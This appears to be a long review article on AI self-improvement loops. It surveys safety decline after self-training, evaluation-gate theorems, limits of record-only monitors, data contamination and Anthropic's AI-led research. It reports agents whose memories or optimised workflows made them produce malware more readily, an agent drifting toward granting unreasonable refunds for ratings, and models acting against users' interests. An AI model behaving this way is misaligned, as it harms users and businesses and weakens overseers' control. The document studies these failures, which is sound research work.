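To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, which uses Python to check answers. The models became less safe on every benchmark used, and the decline was gradual in the two models tested every 10 steps over a 200-step run. Python checked the answers accurately, but it did not check whether the model should refuse a harmful request. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

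The memory and workflow experiments measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and saved strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
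|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. Although this looked harmless, the combining step sometimes favoured detailed, working malware over a harmless simulation. The memory result is harder to interpret because the comparison was with an agent that had no memory. Any long text about solving coding problems, even one the agent had not written, might have made the model less likely to refuse. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

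Memory can also change what an agent tries to achieve. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly deteriorated by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. That single rewarded refund apparently triggered goal drift, a departure from the goal that people intended. The researchers tested only ten queries every ten rounds, so they could not time the change precisely.

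A larger test used 40 hand-written cases in which memories of past successes encouraged a harmful action. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. Misleading experience can therefore cause harm, but because the cases were written by hand, the test doesn't measure how often agents would acquire such experience themselves.

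The tool experiments provide weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases. This is a high rate of insecure programming, but there was no earlier version to compare it with. The researchers also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight public software projects, and the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. Explicitly telling the agents to assess safety raised this to 69%, so the problem was largely that they did not look for danger unless told to.

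### What an acceptance gate can guarantee

A better test could reject many of these changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove that no automatic test can be perfect if there is no limit on how long programs can run. A perfect test would always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject every other change.

Suppose a perfect gate existed and the current program answers a certain question wrongly. A new program could contain a copy of the gate and run it on the proposal to replace the current program with the new one. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The new program is written to answer the question wrongly if the gate accepts the proposal and correctly if the gate rejects it. Accepting therefore lets through a change that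 is not an improvement, and rejecting blocks one that is.

Letting the gate make random choices does not help. If such a gate were right with probability at least two thirds on every proposal, a computer could work through all its possible coin flips and take the more probable verdict. This procedure would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate makes it harder to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

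Either guarantee is possible alone. For example, a gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A more useful gate could require proof that a change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does, but it would miss infinitely many real improvements. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that ordinary gates fail often. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that its mathematics is classical.

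Limits on running time and on the number of proposals restore both guarantees, but only for the score within those limits. If every candidate has T steps to answer, a gate can run each one for T steps and compare the results. The program that defeats a perfect gate no longer works, because it would have to run a copy of this gate, which takes more than T steps.

A gate that accepts only edits that raise the score on a timed test can approve a steady decline in accuracy, even if it measures that score perfectly. Suppose that a program answers ten questions correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores zero. Each edit makes one slow answer fast enough to count and another slow answer wrong, and the gate accepts it because the score rises by one. After five edits, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of correct answers has fallen from 10 to 5. Testing more questions with the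 same time limit would not reveal the loss, but an occasional test with a longer limit would.

### When a record can reveal goal drift

In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues ask whether an agent's own record can show that the agent still serves its authorised goal. The record includes everything the agent can read, such as its inputs, outputs and logs.

In one example, a coding agent has to update service A but can reach it only through an alias, a label that stands for the real address. Someone may have pointed the alias at service B instead. If both services respond identically, the agent's record will be the same whichever one it updates. No monitor that reads only this record can be right in both cases, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. A monitor could tell the cases apart if it also had authenticated information about the service's identity.

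The record is enough to tell whether the agent has kept its goal only if every possible run that keeps the goal would leave a different record from every run that doesn't. "Goal drift" is a broad term here, because the agent may be trying to do exactly what it was told and still have the wrong target.

The paper also gives a rule for spacing outside checks. If each step is correct with probability at least p whenever all earlier steps were correct, then L steps are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest allowable stretch is

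L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With a 95% target, the formula allows 5 steps between checks at a per-step reliability of 0.99, 51 at 0.999, and 512 at 0.9999. The steps need not be independent, but the per-step reliability must hold after every possible run of correct steps.

That condition is hard for an agent that edits itself to meet. If an edit doubles the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, the guaranteed chance of completing 51 steps without an error falls from 95% to about 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 0.999 per step takes about 3,000 independent test steps without an error, and a substantial edit could make those results obsolete.

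Checks must also correct the errors they find. Without checks, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly could be as low as 37%. If a check every 51 steps repairs 99% of the stretches that contain errors and never damages correct work, the chance that any of the 20 checks leaves an error is at most 1%. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, even if the last one was recent.

### Whether the anchor must be human

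Li and colleagues conclude that systems serving human purposes need human judgement. Their mathematical result does not establish this, because it requires only information from outside the agent's record, which a sensor, a database or an authenticated address can supply. The proof also applies to people, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's record faces the same ambiguity as an automated monitor.

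They conclude that only the authority to set and revise goals should stay with people or institutions, and accept that machines can do routine checking. But they define the goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has chosen, so much of the conclusion follows from the definition. This is a reasonable view of who should be in charge, but it does not show that only human judgement can keep a self-improvement loop stable, since running code in Python or applying the rules of Go can correct a system without anyone judging each result.

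Human checks can also make results worse. The paper cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Moser and colleagues' theorem does not cover human decisions, but this does not imply that a person could be a perfect gate, which a computer cannot be.

### The comparison with Eigen's error threshold

An analogy from biology suggests that self-improvement has a sharp limit. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that natural selection can preserve a genetic sequence only if copying is accurate enough. Suppose that a sequence has L symbols, that each has a probability u of being miscopied, and that the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as its competitors. Ignoring mutations that happen to recreate it, the best sequence survives only if

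σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1.

With an error rate u of 0.1% per symbol and a twofold advantage (σ = 2), the longest sustainable sequence has 692 symbols. Beyond that length, copying errors remove the best sequence faster than selection can restore it. The formula for spacing checks has the same form, with p = 1 − u and τ = 1/σ, but a developer chooses the target τ, while σ is a property of the competing sequences.

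As in Eigen's model, correction has to keep pace with new errors, but the analogy otherwise fits self-editing agents poorly. These agents copy unchanged code exactly, their edits are not random misprints, and an archive can preserve the best version indefinitely. The source of failure can also differ. Copying errors cause the damage in Eigen's model, where selection always favours the truly better sequence, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine's faulty experiment selection favoured the wrong agent even though the copying was perfect.

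Retraining is a closer match because each successor can lose something its predecessor knew. Even in retraining, the mixture calculations do not generally produce a sharp threshold. If each round uses the same share of external data, the typical error rises gradually as that share is set lower. Some loops do have thresholds, such as those that decide a label by majority vote, but the voting causes them, not the length of what is copied.

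A direct test on self-editing agents would remove the archive, keep the evaluator fixed and vary the number of edits per generation. A sudden loss of working features above a certain number of edits would support the analogy, while a gradual decline would count against it.

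## What deployed systems and the web show

Commercial AI development resembles a closed loop in that models now write much of the text and code used to build their successors. It is otherwise mostly open, because developers keep using human-written data, test the results and decide what to release. They have the least control over the public web, where the output of earlier models mixes with human writing.

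### Machine-written text on the web

A company that never deliberately trains on its own output may still train on it by crawling the web. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthSentry* that developers should assume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of machine-written text. They propose screening text before training by measuring how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Models usually disagree less about machine-written text. The method scores text by how far these measures are from their normal values in text written before generative AI was widely used.

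Legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so a detector can mistake it for machine output. With a simple threshold, the method raised false alarms four times as often as intended. A more careful calibration brought the rate close to its target.

Such errors can distort any estimate of how much of the web is machine-written. Suppose 10% of pages are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them. The estimated share would be 13.5% if the detector also flags 5% of human-written pages, and 27% if it flags 20% of them.

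Even an exact figure would not give the external share α, because a model-drafted report of yesterday's election contains information that no earlier model had, while a human-written page may only repeat what thousands of others say. Models can also narrow the style of text whose content comes from people. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, covering nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision by a model mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. The revisions corrected errors of meaning less reliably, and they moved the text towards the way the model usually writes. If millions of people revise their writing with the same few models, the style of the web could become more uniform, though a study of translation cannot show how far this has happened.

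Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found that the contamination did not reduce its accuracy. Their experiments were small and used text from a single generation of models, so they provide little evidence about repeated training. The researchers also argue that accumulating data prevents collapse only if developers can tell real text from synthetic. In Turgeman and Tirer's theory, correction works without such labels but becomes extremely slow when less than half of each new batch is real. The share of real text on the web may therefore affect how quickly a model recovers from errors more than whether it recovers.

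### Why better models do not refute collapse

Models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and tasks that take 12 hours two years later. This counts against the popular claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern loops that discard their old data or let the outside signal fade.

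Anthropic does not run such a loop. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the company's sources of training data as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and internal data generation. The first four can bring in new information directly, and generated data can too if an outside check selects it. Progress on benchmarks also can't rule out the loss of rare knowledge, because losing it barely affects an average score.

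Training on model-written data is now routine, and some methods look more closed than they are. In on-policy self-distillation, which Chen and colleagues call the most closed training loop in routine use, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a reference solution or verified feedback. The student generates an answer without it and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. If a person or a proof checker supplied the solution, the loop still includes outside correction, even though the model produces every training signal.

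The method still has characteristic faults. A teacher that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text, and the student may learn this style instead of the reasoning. In models that reason at length, the training can weaken the reflection it was meant to strengthen.

A reliable checker does not guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin on programming models trained with a verifiable right-or-wrong reward. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. Earlier sections described similar collapses when models rewarded their own majority answers. Lin's reward was sound, so something else must have caused the collapse, such as the optimisation itself.

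A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey, shows what an outside measurement can add. It ran all of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, for a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds lasting several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep, without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth of about 4,000 entries. The best human submission scored 0.87.

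During the run, the system's internal development score kept reaching new highs while its external performance stayed flat. The system detected the discrepancy and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It ran autonomously, but it could make this correction only because it had an external result to compare with.

### Which parts of the loop researchers close

The July 2026 survey sorts its 1,250 papers by what each system improves.

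| What improves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use, including outputs, tools and memory | 393 | 31% |
| The model's weights, through training | 340 | 27% |
| The evaluator | 318 | 25% |
| AI research itself | 139 | 11% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 5% |

Chen and colleagues don't count the papers at each degree of closure, but they place nearly all of them in the middle, where a program generates the improvement signal while people audit the results and control deployment. Fully closed loops are rare in every category. Systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better" are the rarest and most consequential.

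After experiments showed that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, papers on that approach became rare. Almost all new systems base their criticism on the results of running code, retrieved documents or another outside signal. Human input also remains valuable in agents' libraries of reusable skills. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models gave no measurable gain.

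These proportions describe research papers, not deployed systems. They depend partly on the survey's search terms, one person checked the classification, and companies publish only some of what they do. The categories record whether people review a change, not whether outside information enters the loop, so the survey can't show in how many systems the outside signal fades to nothing, which is the case that Zenil's revised result covers.

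### Claude's part in building Claude

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own AI self-improvement loop. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

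A faulty change to the code that runs the company's training and products can fail a test or crash a job no matter who wrote it, so the 80% does not mean that the external share is 20%. In one recurring trial, people fixed the goal and the correctness checks in advance. Claude has to make a program that trains a small model run faster, and the program must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026.

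Research with less obvious answers depends more on human choices. In another project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

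Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that Claude can often improve on a known mistake, but they don't show that it generally chooses research directions better than people do.

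By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Work counted as "led" by Claude at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or higher, and none had reached AL5.

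Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the models overestimate AI's share of the work, the figure is too high. If the rating model changed between February and August, that alone could create an apparent trend. Independent people could check for both problems by rating a random sample of records from each month.

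Supervision is also largely automated. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor examined every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 decisions over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them to people. It flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million through this channel. People also supervise agents during ordinary work, but Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

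Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to give third-party evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. This would provide a source of correction from outside the company.

### How much faster development has become

Progress may not speed up as much as automation increases. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate only slightly under a twofold speedup. In its September system card, Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

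In November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a higher estimate. It judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

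These statements differ less than they seem to, because METR's uncertain guess is that AI accounts for only about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7. That is still less than a doubling, although the confidence interval allows for one.

The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders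 cannot examine much of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even so, METR's estimate is good evidence against rapid collapse in the abilities the index measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still control the process and use AI mainly as an assistant, so the estimate is not evidence about a closed loop.

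### Friction instead of collapse

Self-improvement could also slow down without any loss of diversity or accuracy. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses "lossy" to refer to wasted effort rather than lost information. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

Suppose each generation's gain is r times the previous one. If r is above 1, improvement accelerates, as Good imagined. If r is exactly 1, progress is linear, as Lambert expects. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink, and their total approaches five times the first gain. In all three cases, unlike in model collapse, every generation is better than the last.

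Lambert gives three reasons for friction. First, agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but building a leading model requires balancing many goals. A lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. He compares the present excitement to the enthusiasm during his doctorate for automated model design, which never changed his job.

Second, additional agents bring diminishing returns. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

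1 / [(1 − p) + p/k].

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the job would be only ten times faster. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. When n agents make estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent agents. With ρ = 0.1, the average of 10,000 agents is about as accurate as that of ten independent ones. This lack of variety within one generation would limit progress even if no variety disappeared between generations.

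Third, research needs expensive computing power, and people will keep deciding who gets it. How much this matters depends on whether extra research labour can substitute for computing power. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of four leading laboratories by Whitfill and Wu, in which the answer depended on the model used. Labour could substitute for computing power in one model, but the two were needed together in another, which accounted for the size of the largest experiments.

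METR's findings are some evidence against strong friction so far. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But one year of progress at double speed could be the start of exponential growth or a one-time shift to a faster linear rate. Anthropic's code-review bottleneck is the kind of limit that Lambert describes, and hiring more reviewers or building better tests could relieve it without adding new data to the model's training.
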